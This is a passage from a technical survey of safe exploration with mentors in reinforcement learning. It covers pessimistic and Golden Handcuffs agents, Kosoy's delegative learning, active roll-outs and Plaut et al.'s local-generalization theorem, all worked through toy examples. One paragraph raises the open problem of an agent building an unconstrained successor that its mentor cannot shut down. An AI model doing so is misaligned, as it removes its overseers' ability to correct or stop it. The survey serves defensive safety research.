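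They have only an informal argument for more complicated worlds. They ask how often people fail to exploit patterns that their own observations make 99% likely to be real, and hesitantly answer "very often". A 99% pessimistic agent should exploit these patterns. But the safety theorem may require far more than 99% pessimism, and an agent with β = 1 − 10⁻⁸ can be expected to exploit only patterns that are almost certain.

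This may still leave the agent plenty of room to outperform its mentor, because evidence for a recurring pattern accumulates quickly. If each observation is twice as likely when the pattern is real, 27 observations turn even odds into more than 100 million to one. The agent can learn this way that B gives more reward than A, since it sees the reward each time the mentor plays B, but it can't learn anything about C.

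### Golden Handcuffs

Ebtekar and Cohen's Golden Handcuffs agent maximizes ordinary expected reward rather than searching for a worst world. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior includes worlds in which the reward can be −L, for some large L. After a long run of true rewards, the agent expects rewards near the top of the range it considers possible, so it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new.

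Suppose the agent knows that B gives 0.8, and assigns probability p to an untried action leading to −L forever and 1 − p to its giving 1 forever. It prefers the untried action only if

(1 − p) − pL > 0.8

which means p < 0.2/(L + 1). With L = 999, the agent must be more than 99.98% sure that the action is good. Mentee would need to be 80% sure, and a pessimistic agent with β = 0.99 would need to be more than 99% sure.

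The agent hands control to a mentor in two circumstances. The first, a safety trigger, is when the best expected value available falls to −1 or below. A mentor then takes the next step. A 2/(L + 1) probability of receiving −L forever is enough to activate this trigger. If L = 999, that probability is 0.2%.

The second trigger is random. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), the agent picks a mentor at random and lets that mentor act for ln t/(6(1 − γ)) steps. Without these periods, the agent might overlook good strategies that its mentors know.

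Safety hand-overs are limited in number. Over the agent's endless life, their expected number is at most

(L/(1 − γ)) ln(1/w)

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. With L = 999, γ = 0.99 and w = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit is about 6.9 million. It is finite because worlds that predict negative rewards lose weight each time the rewards turn out otherwise. The agent's confidence that rewards will *never* be negative may grow more slowly than any computable function, but its confidence about the near future usually grows much faster, and discounting makes the near future matter most.

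Random hand-overs never stop, but the share of the agent's time they take up slowly shrinks. The figures below are for γ = 0.99 and the four-action mentor. They assume that the agent plays B whenever it is in control and that no safety hand-overs occur.

| Around step | Chance of starting a random hand-over | Length in steps | Share of steps the mentor takes | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
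| 10³ | 10% | 115 | 93% | 0.55 |
| 10⁶ | 1% | 230 | 70% | 0.61 |
| 10⁹ | 0.1% | 345 | 26% | 0.73 |
| 10¹² | 0.01% | 461 | 4% | 0.79 |

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, with this schedule, the agent competes with the best of its mentors. At some steps, a mentor taking over from the same history might still do better than the agent by at least ε. For any ε > 0, the expected number of such steps among the first T grows more slowly than T^(2/3+ε), so their expected share tends to zero. The result covers every mentor with a more than negligible probability of being picked in the lottery.

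Having a rate is an improvement on Cohen and Hutter's theorem, but the constants are enormous. The bound on the sum of the squared gaps in value contains the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). That sum can never exceed T, so the bound is uninformative until T is above 216(L + 1)⁶. This is about 2 × 10²⁰ steps for L = 999, and doubling L multiplies it by about 64. The agent may learn much faster in practice, but nobody has tested this yet.

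### Why a new event lowers the predicted value

The size of L determines which events the agent avoids. Let K(E) be the length, in bits, of the shortest program that can decide from the history and the latest action whether E is happening. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

L ≥ 2^(K(E)+C)

then the reward-maximizing part of the agent never causes E until a mentor has done so. The C in this formula is a constant that depends on the programming language, not on E, and has nothing to do with the action C. Each extra bit in the description of E doubles the required L.

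A program that reads the history and halts when E first happens needs about K(E) bits. We can attach it to any world-model that fits the agent's experience and add the rule that every reward is −L once the program halts. The combined model is longer than the original by K(E) bits plus a fixed amount, so its prior weight is a fixed fraction p of the original's, where p is roughly 2^(−K(E)). As with μ_E, experience cannot change this ratio until E happens.

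The same construction works for every model that fits the agent's experience. When E happens, the agent must therefore assign a probability of at least p to receiving −L forever. Everything else is worth at most 1, so its expected value is at most

1 − (L + 1)p

If p = 1/1,000 and L = 1,999, this equals −1 and a mentor takes over. The calculation also applies to an action that is about to cause E. The reward-maximizing part takes the best action only if it is worth more than −1, so it never takes an action that would make E happen for the first time.

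Cohen and Hutter's theorem guarantees only with high probability that the agent won't break precedent, and its bound depends on the prior weight of the true world. Ebtekar and Cohen's guarantee holds with certainty and doesn't depend on how complicated the environment is. It can also require more than one precedent, so that a single slip by a mentor isn't enough. If L is 1,000 times the minimum, mentors must have caused E at least 36 times before the reward-maximizing part can cause it.

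Whether this protects people depends on how simply a program can describe what they fear. "The agent has just played D" is about as simple as an event can be. "Someone has been hurt" is simple in English, but a program that recognizes it in camera images might need thousands of bits. For a 1,000-bit program, L would have to exceed 10³⁰⁰. The program must also recognize the event by the time the agent acts. If the agent uses a slow poison, the program has to recognize the poisoning, because by the time the victim dies it is too late to stop the agent.

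The proof also needs a prior that contains every such variant of every computable world, which no computer can calculate with. Limiting the agent to events that a program can recognize quickly would make it computable but still very slow. Ebtekar and Cohen hope that neural networks approximate the ideal prior well enough for a practical version. An approximation that left out some variants would lose the guarantee for the corresponding events.

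The agent might also build a successor that lacks its constraints. The agent plans as if it would never have to hand over control. Ebtekar and Cohen compare this to an agent that plans as if its off switch did nothing and so makes no effort to protect the switch. They expect their design to be more robust because the trigger for handing over control is internal to the agent, and a mentor that takes over can redirect the agent or shut it down. But the mentor may be unable to stop a successor that is already running, and they leave this problem open.

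### Getting ahead of every mentor

With several mentors, the agent can outperform each of them by matching whichever is best at the moment. Suppose conditions alternate between two sets every 10,000 steps. One mentor earns 0.8 per step under the first and 0.5 under the second, while another does the reverse, so each averages 0.65. With γ = 0.99, the value at most steps depends almost entirely on current conditions, so the best mentor's value is nearly always close to 0.8. The theorem requires the agent to match that value at all but a vanishing share of steps, so in the long run it averages about 0.8, more than either mentor could earn alone.

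With one mentor, the theorem guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the mentor, but the agent may do better by recombining what it has seen. In the grid, Mentee's mentor wandered at random, and Mentee could learn from this where the rewards were and go back to them directly.

However, a new combination of familiar actions can be an unprecedented event. Suppose L is large enough to cover "B three times in a row", and nobody has done that yet. The reward-maximizing part can then play B, B, A repeatedly, for an average of 0.7. This beats the mentor's 0.53, but the agent can't play B every time until the mentor has set enough precedents.

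The mentor will set a precedent sooner than it would by itself. Acting alone, it plays three Bs in a row about once in 1,000 steps. If it takes over just after the agent has played two Bs, it completes the run 10% of the time. The run is harmless in this example, but it would not be if the third B were fatal. Ebtekar and Cohen note that mentors inherit the consequences of others' actions, and that more study is needed on whether mentors can still avoid bad events from there.

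### Why C stays out of reach

The proof that keeps the agent away from D also keeps it away from C if L is large enough, in which case the agent never plays C until a mentor does. "The agent has just played C" is as simple an event as "the agent has just played D", and the proof doesn't depend on whether the event is good. Even an excellent tip would not help, because the same tip could also occur in a world where C leads to −L forever. Lowering L until the agent might try C would also remove the protection against D.

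The pessimistic agent has the same limitation. As β approaches 1, the probability that it ever takes an action the mentor would never take tends to zero, provided a program can recognize such actions within the computing limits. Cohen and Hutter present this as a safety result, but it applies equally to C and D in the four-action example.

A good outcome can fall outside the restriction if its description is long enough, but so can an equally complex catastrophe. Some simple events are unimportant. For example, a round step number has a short description, so with a large L the agent may hand over to a mentor just because it has reached one.

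C becomes available if one of the mentors plays it. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest using more powerful or more adventurous mentors, if formal verification can show that they are safe. A mentor that played C 1% of the time could eventually supply enough precedents. But the agent gives every mentor control at random, so it takes on the risks of the least careful one.

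## Can an agent reach the optimum when its mentor is safe but rarely makes the best choice?

The theorems about pessimistic agents guarantee only the mentor's level of performance, apart from one coin-tossing example. Kosoy proves a stronger result for *delegative reinforcement learning*, in which an agent that knows the reward function can delegate any single action to a mentor. If the mentor avoids traps and sometimes makes the best choice, the agent's average regret against the optimum tends to zero as it plans further ahead, even if the mentor performs poorly on average.

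### The ε-sane mentor

Kosoy's setting is a finite Markov decision process, which means that there are finitely many states and that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. A mentor is *ε-sane* if it meets two conditions in every state:

1. It never takes an action that lowers the best long-run value still available.
2. It takes an optimal action with probability greater than ε. "Optimal" here means optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

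The first condition allows the mentor to lose reward as long as the loss is temporary. If we leave action C out of the four-action example for now, playing A forgoes 0.3 of reward but does no lasting damage, and the mentor never plays D. B is then optimal, and the mentor plays it 10% of the time, so this mentor is ε-sane for any ε below 0.1.

The definition also accounts for actions that are harmless when taken one time in ten but harmful when taken every time. Suppose taking action B ten times in a row would break a machine. Having just taken B nine times in a row would then be a separate state, and a mentor that still took B there 10% of the time would not be sane.

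### How the agent decides when to ask

The agent begins with N equally weighted hypotheses. Each one describes both how the world responds to actions and how the mentor chooses them, and the mentor is ε-sane in all of them. The agent then works as follows:

1. At the start of each interval of T steps, it draws a hypothesis at random according to the current weights.
2. At each step, it finds an optimal action under that hypothesis.
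3. It takes this action if every surviving hypothesis gives the mentor a positive probability of taking it. Otherwise it delegates and watches what the mentor does.
4. After every step it updates the weights by Bayes' rule, and it discards any hypothesis whose weight falls below a threshold η.
5. If it discards the hypothesis it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates when there is none.

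The test works because a sane mentor takes only safe actions. If the mentor might take an action under every surviving hypothesis, that action is safe under all of them, including the true one if it has survived. The agent can therefore know that an action is safe before it knows which hypothesis is true.

Suppose A, B and D are three unlabelled buttons. The agent knows the rewards and the mentor's habits, but not which button is which, so it has six hypotheses. Each button is D under two of them, so the agent delegates to the mentor. If the mentor presses A, the reward of 0.5 identifies that button, and two hypotheses remain. An agent following either one would choose the button it takes to be B, but that button is D under the other hypothesis, and the mentor never presses D. The agent therefore keeps delegating until the mentor presses B, after which it can press B without help.

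It takes ten delegations on average for the mentor to first play B, and these earn 2.7 less reward than always playing B would. The agent may also play A for the rest of an interval after its hypothesis turns out to be false. This can happen at most twice, so with T = 10 the agent loses at most another 5.4. Its expected reward over 1,000 steps is therefore at least 791, compared with 530 for the mentor, and it never enters the trap.

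The evidence in this example is decisive, but evidence usually accumulates gradually, so a hypothesis may become very improbable without becoming impossible. When the agent discards such a hypothesis, it risks discarding the true one, and it could then enter a trap that its mentor would always avoid. Kosoy shows that the chance of ever discarding the true hypothesis is at most η(N − 1), which is 5% for six hypotheses and η = 0.01. So in general the agent matches its mentor's safety only in the limit, as the planning horizon grows and η shrinks.

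### What the theorem guarantees

Averaged over the N hypotheses, the agent's normalized regret against the optimum is at most

c [ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + (1 − γ)T ln N (1/ε + |A|)/η²]

Here |A| is the number of actions, c is the same constant for every problem, and τ measures how large the loss from a recoverable mistake can be. The four terms cover, in order, the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, the loss from planning only to the end of each interval, the time spent following false hypotheses, and the loss from delegating.

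A smaller η makes the first term smaller but the last two larger. Kosoy balances them by letting η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4) while T grows in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink as (1 − γ)^(1/4). For γ close enough to 1, the regret under each hypothesis is less than

c [N⁶ ln N (1/ε + |A|)(τ + 1)]^(1/4) (1 − γ)^(1/4)

The number of delegations over the agent's endless life is unlikely to be much larger than

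[N⁶ (ln N)³ (1/ε + |A|)³ / (1 − γ)]^(1/4)

| Change | Bound on normalized regret | Bound on delegations |
|---|---|---|
| Planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), 10,000 times longer | 10 times smaller | 10 times larger |
| 1/ε plus the number of actions 16 times larger | 2 times larger | 8 times larger |
| Twice as many hypotheses | At least 2.8 times larger | At least 2.8 times larger |

The agent can delegate only a limited number of times because it learns from each delegation. It delegates when the hypothesis it is following, which has a weight of at least η, gives the mentor a probability above ε of taking the recommended action, while other hypotheses with a combined weight of at least η give that action zero probability. The mentor's choice therefore helps the agent distinguish between them. Kosoy proves that each delegation reduces the agent's uncertainty by at least η ln(1 + ε(1 − ε)^(1/ε −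 1)) nats on average. The agent starts with ln N nats of uncertainty, so it can't keep delegating indefinitely.

With six hypotheses, ε = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this argument gives an upper bound of about 4,700 delegations, although the agent with the three buttons needs only ten on average. The regret bound is looser still. Even if c were 1, the planning horizon would have to exceed about 200 million steps before the bound guaranteed that this agent beats its mentor. The theorem is more useful for showing that an agent can reach the optimum than for predicting how long that takes.

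An agent that always delegated would be safe but would not satisfy the regret bound. Kosoy illustrates this with a multi-armed bandit, a problem with one state in which every action is safe. Even a mentor that chooses at random is ε-sane there if ε is below 1/|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. If one of ten actions gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0, the random mentor's average reward stays at 0.1 per step. The learning agent's average approaches 1, because it uses the mentor to establish which actions are safe and then chooses among them by reward.

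### When the mentor never makes the best choice

If C is available again, it becomes the optimal action. The mentor never plays C, so it isn't ε-sane for any ε and the theorem doesn't apply. Another of Kosoy's results, a lemma in *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017), covers part of this case. It compares the agent with any chosen reference policy instead of the optimal one, and requires the mentor to be sane relative to that policy. The four-action mentor qualifies if the reference policy is "always B". The agent can then approach 0.8 per step even with C available, but the lemma doesn't guarantee 1.0.

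The mentor would not need to play C often. If it played C slightly more than 1% of the time instead of slightly more than 10%, ε would fall from 0.1 to 0.01. With four actions, this would raise 1/ε + |A| from 14 to 104, multiplying the regret bound by about 1.7 and the delegation bound by about 4.5.

### The value of knowing the reward

The agent's advantages over a pure imitator are that it knows the reward of each state and treats the mentor's choices as evidence of what is safe rather than as behaviour to reproduce. If the rewards of A and B were swapped, this agent would switch from B to A, while an imitator would keep behaving as before.

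*Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2017) studies the harder case where the reward is unknown. The agent must learn from the mentor which actions are valuable as well as which are safe, so the mentor must favour better actions. Its probability of entering a trap must also fall rapidly as the planning horizon t grows. In one example with three actions, the first leads to a trap, the second gives a reward of 0 and the third gives a reward of 1. A mentor that takes the third action only slightly more often than the second averages about 0.5 per step. The agent delegates for a number of steps proportional to t^(2/3), sees which action the mentor prefers, and then repeats that action, so its average reward is nearly 1 per step.

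The same strategy would fail with the four-action mentor, because its favourite action is A. The agent would settle on A and earn 0.5, less than the mentor's 0.53. Observing B's higher reward lets the agent go against the mentor's preference. Kosoy's *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) covers an intermediate case. It gives a regret bound for an agent that cannot see its reward directly but can estimate it through an experiment, which may reduce its reward.

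If B causes a harm that the reward doesn't record, the agent makes that harm more frequent, as a quantilizer does. If the mentor chose B only 0.2% of the time, an agent with ε = 0.001 could learn to play B at every step, causing the harm 500 times as often. A quantilizer's designer can limit this increase by choosing a larger q. The delegating agent has no such setting, because it can always take any action that the mentor might take.

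### Asking for a trial run instead of a mentor's choice

In *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard et al., 2019), the learner can also ask for outside help, but it chooses the policy. It requests *roll-outs*, trial runs of a policy it specifies, instead of trying that policy itself. In a large class of environments with irreversible mistakes, its "active regret" over T steps grows no faster than √T, and the roll-outs contain only on the order of log T steps in total. In small grid worlds, it outperformed two standard algorithms, R-Max and UCRL.

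Kosoy's unnormalized regret grows as T^(3/4), where T is the planning horizon, while the bound of Maillard and colleagues grows as √T. Over 100 million steps, these are one million and 10,000, before constants are included. But Plaut and colleagues point out that the second bound contains a parameter that depends on the environment, so the two rates are hard to compare directly. Kosoy's mentor also needs good judgment, while whoever supplies the roll-outs only has to carry out a policy and report what happens.

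Roll-outs could let the learner find C without a mentor choosing it first. The learner could request one roll-out of each untried action, see that C yields 1.0 at every step, and play C from then on. But whoever or whatever performs the roll-outs would also have to play D. That is harmless in an accurate simulator, but in the real world the helper would make the irreversible mistake instead of the learner. Kosoy designed her method for tasks such as surgery and controlling a spaceship, in cases where a simulation can't capture everything that matters. In those cases, a mentor that already knows what to avoid is easier to justify than one that performs the agent's experiments.

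### Mentors that cannot prevent every catastrophe

The ε-sane mentor has to be safe in every state, including states that only the agent would get into. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, relaxes this requirement for *corrupt* states, where neither the reward signal nor the mentor is reliable. The mentor needs to be sane only in the uncorrupted states, but it must never take an action that could lead out of them. There must also always be a nearly optimal action that is certain to avoid corruption. The regret then shrinks at the same rate as before. According to MIRI, the general protection against traps also covers harmful changes to the agent itself.

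Kosoy calls even the relaxed condition "unrealistic for humans in the real world", because the mentor must already be able to avoid any catastrophe. The condition is hardest to meet when a disaster is pending. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of striking at each step until somebody prevents it. Every wasted step then lowers the long-run value by about 1%. A sane mentor cannot waste any, so it would have to carry out the best possible rescue by itself.

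*Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* therefore divides the uncorrupted states into safe and dangerous ones. The mentor must still preserve all long-run value in the safe states, but in the dangerous ones it may lose a little at each step. For example, suppose averting a disaster takes 20 correct button presses in a row. A counter shows progress, and a wrong press resets it to zero. The mentor presses one of two buttons at random, and the disaster has a 0.1% chance of striking at each step, so the mentor has about a 0.05% chance of finishing in time. An agent that has learned which button moves the counter forward needs 20 steps and succeeds about 98% of the time.

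Kosoy proves that in some limiting cases the agent averts the catastrophe with probability close to 1, although the mentor alone would fail with probability close to 1. The agent is then both safer and more successful than its mentor. This result requires the catastrophe to be rare compared with the time the best policy takes to prevent it, and the mentor's actions must still be sane in the case where the catastrophe is not pending. Kosoy considers this reasonably realistic. In her informal account, the agent must be able to bring about a state of the world that the mentor would endorse and in which the mentor could prevent any remaining catastrophe.

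A mentor may also be safe according to its own beliefs but not know what the world is really like. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* covers such mentors. If the agent's prior treats the mentor's beliefs as well calibrated, the agent eventually does about as well as possible *according to those beliefs*. That may be the best we can expect when the agent learns about danger from its mentor, but it means the safety argument depends partly on the mentor's calibration. In a discussion of *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, one commenter raises the same issue about a later variant of delegation, which still relies on people to give well-calibrated probabilities of success. Mentors that sometimes enter traps by mistake raise further problems, which a later section discusses.

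### The list of hypotheses

The guarantee also assumes that the list of hypotheses contains the truth about both the world and the mentor. Suppose the mentor never presses a certain button because it is fatal, but every hypothesis on the list gives the mentor some chance of pressing it. The agent will regard the button as safe and may press it without asking. If the agent observes something impossible under every remaining hypothesis, the algorithm has no correct way to continue. Kosoy suggests starting again with equal weights, but notes that this choice doesn't matter to the proof, where such cases already count as failures.

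A longer list is more likely to contain the true hypothesis. Kosoy extends the result to countably infinite lists, provided the mentor is ε-sane with the same ε throughout. The agent's average regret still tends to zero under each hypothesis, but no single rate covers them all. A fixed finite list does have such a rate, but the designer must choose η and T for a particular discount factor, so an agent tuned for one planning horizon has no guarantee for a much longer one.

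The theorem covers irreversible mistakes. In a comment on the 2017 post, Michael Cohen objects that the result seems to apply only to *ergodic* worlds, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. He points to a step in a proof that drops all states the agent can't reach from the start. That step doesn't remove traps, because the agent can reach them from the start even though it can't get back.

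The number of hypotheses is a more serious limitation. Six were enough in the button example because the agent had to choose in only one state. Ten such states, each with its own unknown arrangement of the three buttons, would require 6¹⁰ hypotheses, or about 60 million. The factor N^(3/2) in the regret bound would then be about 470 billion. Plaut and colleagues describe Kosoy's bound as linear in the number of states, but she gives it in terms of the number of hypotheses and leaves a bound based on states to future work. They also point out that computing the weights is intractable without strong assumptions, such as a short list of hypotheses.

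If the number of states is finite, the agent can ask about each one and remember the answer. Plaut and colleagues object that exactly the same state never occurs twice in the real world. Every state would then be new to the agent. What the mentor did in one state would show that an action is safe in another only if the hypotheses already connected the two.

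## How can an agent act safely in situations its mentor never faced?

If no state ever recurs, the agent has to apply the mentor's advice about one state to other states, and it needs a way to tell when that is safe. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proposed a formal assumption for this in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*. Plaut and colleagues later used the assumption to prove their no-regret theorem for worlds with traps and infinitely many states.

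### Local generalization

Each state is a list of n numbers, so any two states have an ordinary straight-line distance. Let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids a catastrophe when the agent takes it in state s, and let π^m(s) be the mentor's action in s. *Local generalization* means that, for some constant L and any two states s and s′,

|μ(s, π^m(s)) − μ(s, π^m(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Suppose the agent sees an X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot (state s) and knows what the mentor advised for a 3 mm spot (state s′). The first term on the left is the chance of avoiding a catastrophe if the agent asks the mentor about the 3.1 mm spot and follows the advice. The second is the chance if it reuses the advice for the 3 mm spot. The right-hand side is L times the distance between the two states. If L is 0.1 per millimetre, reusing the advice changes the chance by at most 0.01. Reusing advice about a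 9 mm spot could lower the chance by as much as 0.59, so that advice would be of little use.

The mentor may still switch abruptly between actions, as long as both are about equally safe near the switch. For example, a driver may pass an obstacle on the left from one starting position and on the right from another a centimetre away.

Local generalization resembles *Lipschitz continuity*, a more common assumption, which says that the result of any fixed action changes only gradually from state to state:

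|μ(s, a) − μ(s′, a)| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Lipschitz continuity limits how much one action's safety can differ between two states, s and s′, to L times the distance between them. Local generalization compares the mentor's actions for s and s′ when both are played in s. If the mentor always takes the safest action, Lipschitz continuity implies local generalization with constant 2L. In s′, the mentor's action for s′ is at least as safe as its action for s. Moving from s′ to s changes each action's safety by at most L times the distance, so in s the action for s′ is less safe than the action for s by at most 2L times the distance.

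Lipschitz continuity doesn't guarantee local generalization when the mentor is mediocre. Suppose action A is safe in every state and action D is fatal in every state, and the mentor plays A on one side of a line and D on the other. Lipschitz continuity holds because neither action's effect varies between states, but an agent that copies D on the mentor's A side dies where the mentor would have survived. Local generalization can also hold where Lipschitz continuity fails. If a storm suddenly makes every action 10% riskier, the mentor's advice from just before the storm is still as good as its advice during it.

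### What happens without the assumption

Plaut and colleagues show in the earlier paper that an agent cannot avoid catastrophe without local generalization, even if the mentor's policy is easy to learn. In their proof, the state is a random number between 0 and 1. The mentor takes action 1 inside one short interval unknown to the agent and action 0 everywhere else, and any action that differs from the mentor's is fatal.

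For example, suppose the agent runs for a million steps and makes 1,000 queries, and the secret interval is one of about 31,600 equal sections. A query in any other section shows only that the secret is not there, so the agent has about a 3% chance of finding the secret section. About 32 of the million states fall inside that section, so an agent that hasn't found it will almost certainly have to act there without knowing it. The chance of a fatal error is therefore about 97%. As T grows, this chance tends to 1 for any agent that queries on a share of steps that tends to zero.

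Local generalization is not enough by itself either. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, each with its own safe action. With L = 1, the wrong action adds a risk of at most 1/20,000 (in the middle of a section) and 1/40,000 on average. An agent that makes 1,000 queries must guess in at least 9,000 sections. It guesses wrong in about 450,000 steps and has about a one in 77,000 chance of surviving all of them, while the mentor is certain to survive.

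The mentor's policy must therefore also be learnable, meaning it belongs to a known set of policies that isn't too flexible. When there are two actions, a standard measure of flexibility is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of states for which the policies in the set can produce every possible pattern of actions. It is 2 for policies that take action 1 only within a single interval. It can't be 3 because any interval that contains the outer two of three points also contains the middle one.

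A finite VC dimension d is enough if the states are *σ-smooth*, meaning that no group of states is ever more than 1/σ times as likely as it would be under some fixed distribution. If an adversary can choose each state exactly, the theorem requires a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of flexibility.

### When the agent acts and when it asks

The agent combines an ordinary learning algorithm with a check for unfamiliar states. At each step it does the following:

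1. The learner proposes an action, based on some of the mentor's past answers.
2. The agent searches its stored answers for the nearest state in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If this state is within a distance ε, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it makes a query, does what the mentor does, and stores the state and the answer.
4. With a small fixed probability, it uses the mentor's answer to train the learner, making a query if it hasn't already made one.

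The search in step 2 covers only stored cases in which the mentor's answer matches the proposal. If the learner proposes sending the patient home and the nearest stored X-ray is almost identical but led to a biopsy, that X-ray doesn't count. The agent asks the mentor unless it has another nearby case in which the mentor sent the patient home.

In the concrete version, the learner gives a weight to each of a finite number of policies that approximate the full set. It proposes each action with probability equal to the share of the total weight on policies that choose that action. After a training answer, it multiplies the weight of every policy that differed from the mentor's answer by 1/e, or about 0.37. The agent needs to know the set of policies and be able to compute the distance in step 2, but it doesn't need to know L.

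### From few errors to high reward

The proof consists of three *reductions*, each of which turns an algorithm for an easier problem into one for a harder problem.

The starting point is a learner that sees the mentor's answer after every step and is judged only on how often it predicts that answer correctly. If the set of policies contains the mentor's, it makes on the order of d log T + 1/σ errors in T steps. The first reduction lets the learner see only about k answers, at random times, which multiplies its errors by up to about T/k. With one-dimensional states and T = 1,000,000, Plaut and colleagues' choice of k is about 32,000, so T/k is about 32.

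Any of those errors could be fatal, so the second reduction adds the check for unfamiliar states to limit the harm from each one. The agent acts without the mentor's help only if the mentor took the same action in some state within distance ε. By local generalization, that action is at most Lε less safe than the mentor's choice. In the one-dimensional example, ε is 0.001, so 32 errors add a total risk of at most about 0.032L.

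The total added risk has to shrink as T grows. Even an average added risk of 0.1% per step would make catastrophe almost certain over a million steps. The agent therefore chooses a smaller ε the longer it is going to run.

The third reduction moves from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, without changing the algorithm. The agent never observes μ, so its behaviour cannot depend on μ, and the bound on added risk holds for every μ that satisfies local generalization, including functions unrelated to disasters. Plaut and colleagues let μ be the probability that the next state belongs to a given set, which can be any set of states. They assume that following the mentor's advice from a similar state changes these probabilities only slightly. The bound then implies that the agent enters each set nearly as often as the mentor does. In the example, the agent's and mentor's probabilities differ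 by at most about 0.032L at any step.

They then split the regret into two parts:

*State part* = the mentor's reward in its own states − the reward its actions would earn in the agent's states

*Action part* = the reward the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states − the agent's reward

The middle quantity cancels when the parts are added. For an agent in Hell whose mentor is in Heaven, the action part is zero and the state part is the whole loss. In the one-dimensional example with L = 1, the state part is at most about 0.032 per step, or 32,000 in total. The action part totals at most about 32, because the agent's choice differs from the mentor's in only about 32 steps and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

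### The cost of extra dimensions

In the version that appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Plaut and colleagues describe this as possibly the first formal proof that an agent can obtain high reward while becoming self-sufficient in an unknown, unbounded, high-stakes world without resets. The final bounds are of the following order:

Regret against the mentor: L T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d log T + 1/σ)

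Queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) (d + 1/σ + E[Dⁿ])

Here D is the largest distance between any two states the agent meets. The exponent of T is below 1 for every n, so both the average regret and the share of steps with a query tend to zero. But as n grows, the exponent gets very close to 1. The table gives the values for a million steps, keeping only the power of T.

| Dimensions n | Threshold ε | Queries (and regret) | Share of steps | Steps of life before the share falls to 10% |
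|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 32,000 | 3% | 10⁴ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 10⁶ |
| 10 | 0.285 | 534,000 | 53% | 10²² |
| 100 | 0.872 | 934,000 | 93% | 10²⁰² |

The agent needs a stored answer close to every state it may meet, and the number of answers needed to cover a space grows exponentially with its dimension. Halving ε doubles that number in one dimension and multiplies it by 1,024 in ten. The threshold is therefore much looser in ten dimensions, and the agent compensates by training its learner on far more answers.

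The table leaves out factors that raise the regret bound. With d = 1 and T = 1,000,000, log T is about 14, which raises the bound from 32,000 to about 440,000 for one dimension, and to more than the total reward available for ten dimensions.

Traps don't seem to cause this problem. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko obtained the same power of T in 2012 for infinite state spaces in which every error is recoverable. A more promising remedy is to give the agent a large set of the mentor's past decisions at the start, so it doesn't have to query the mentor across the whole space.

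The earlier paper also contains a simpler algorithm for one dimension, with explicit constants. It suits mentors that switch actions at only a few points. The agent divides the line into short sections, asks the mentor once in each, and reuses the answer throughout the section. After a certain number of visits to a section, it splits the section in half and asks again in the half that has no answer. Suppose the states lie between 0 and 1, the mentor switches actions once, and L = 1. With initial sections of length 0.0001, the agent makes at most 50,000 queries in a million steps, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is at most four percentage points below the mentor's, even if an adversary picks every state.

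### Why the agent stays level with its mentor

These agents can handle new states, but they are not designed to do better there than the mentor would. The four-action example shows why if we add a dial that gives a random reading between 0 and 1 at every step. We add the dial because the theorem requires the mentor to give a fixed answer in each state. The mentor plays B when the reading is above 0.9 and A otherwise, which gives the same average reward of 0.53. The rewards and the trap don't depend on the dial.

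The agent also learns to switch at 0.9. Over a million steps it earns about 530,000, while always playing B would earn 800,000. It never discovers that always playing B would earn more because, like a pure imitator, it does not use rewards. Plaut and colleagues present ignoring rewards as a strength, since their guarantee requires less information.

Measuring success by regret against the mentor doesn't encourage improvement either. Kosoy's agent meets the stronger standard of regret against the optimum, but it knows the rewards.

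The theorem sets no limit on how far the agent can outperform the mentor, but its proof implies one. The agent departs from the mentor's choices so rarely that it gains little directly, and the bound on the difference between their states limits gains as well as losses. Its average gain over the mentor must therefore tend to zero, just as its average loss does. Plaut and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their argument for this particular algorithm. In the dial example, about 32 departures could raise or lower the total reward by no more than about 10 units.

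Even if the agent were given the rewards, it would not have enough information to know that B is safe everywhere. It could infer little from local generalization about B at a reading of 0.3, since the nearest state in which the mentor plays B is 0.6 away. Even if the agent knew that L was only 0.01, it could not rule out that playing B at every reading would add an average risk of about 0.4% per step, which would give it a 98% chance of catastrophe within 1,000 steps. B is in fact harmless at every reading, but the agent would need more evidence to know this, such as its own measurements of how quickly the danger changes.

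### New states and new actions

A situation can be new because the state is new or because the action is. The algorithm can handle a new state if the action is familiar. For example, if the dial shows 0.41237 for the first time and the mentor has played A at 0.412, the agent can play A without asking the mentor.

An action the mentor never takes can't pass the check, because the agent has no stored answer that matches it. If the learner proposes C or D, the agent queries the mentor, who plays A or B instead. The agent is therefore safe from D but can never obtain C's reward. The theorem also doesn't account for similarity between actions. If the mentor has only ever used a steering angle of 5 degrees, 5.1 degrees counts as a new action unless the designer treats the two as the same.

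The agent also queries the mentor when a state is far from all earlier ones, so the mentor needs to know what to do there. The proof assumes the mentor has an answer for every state, but not that the answer is good. If the mentor has never faced anything similar either, the agent inherits whatever risk the mentor takes. In the earlier paper, Plaut and colleagues say that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid the application if no such mentor exists.

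### How well can programs recognize unfamiliar states?

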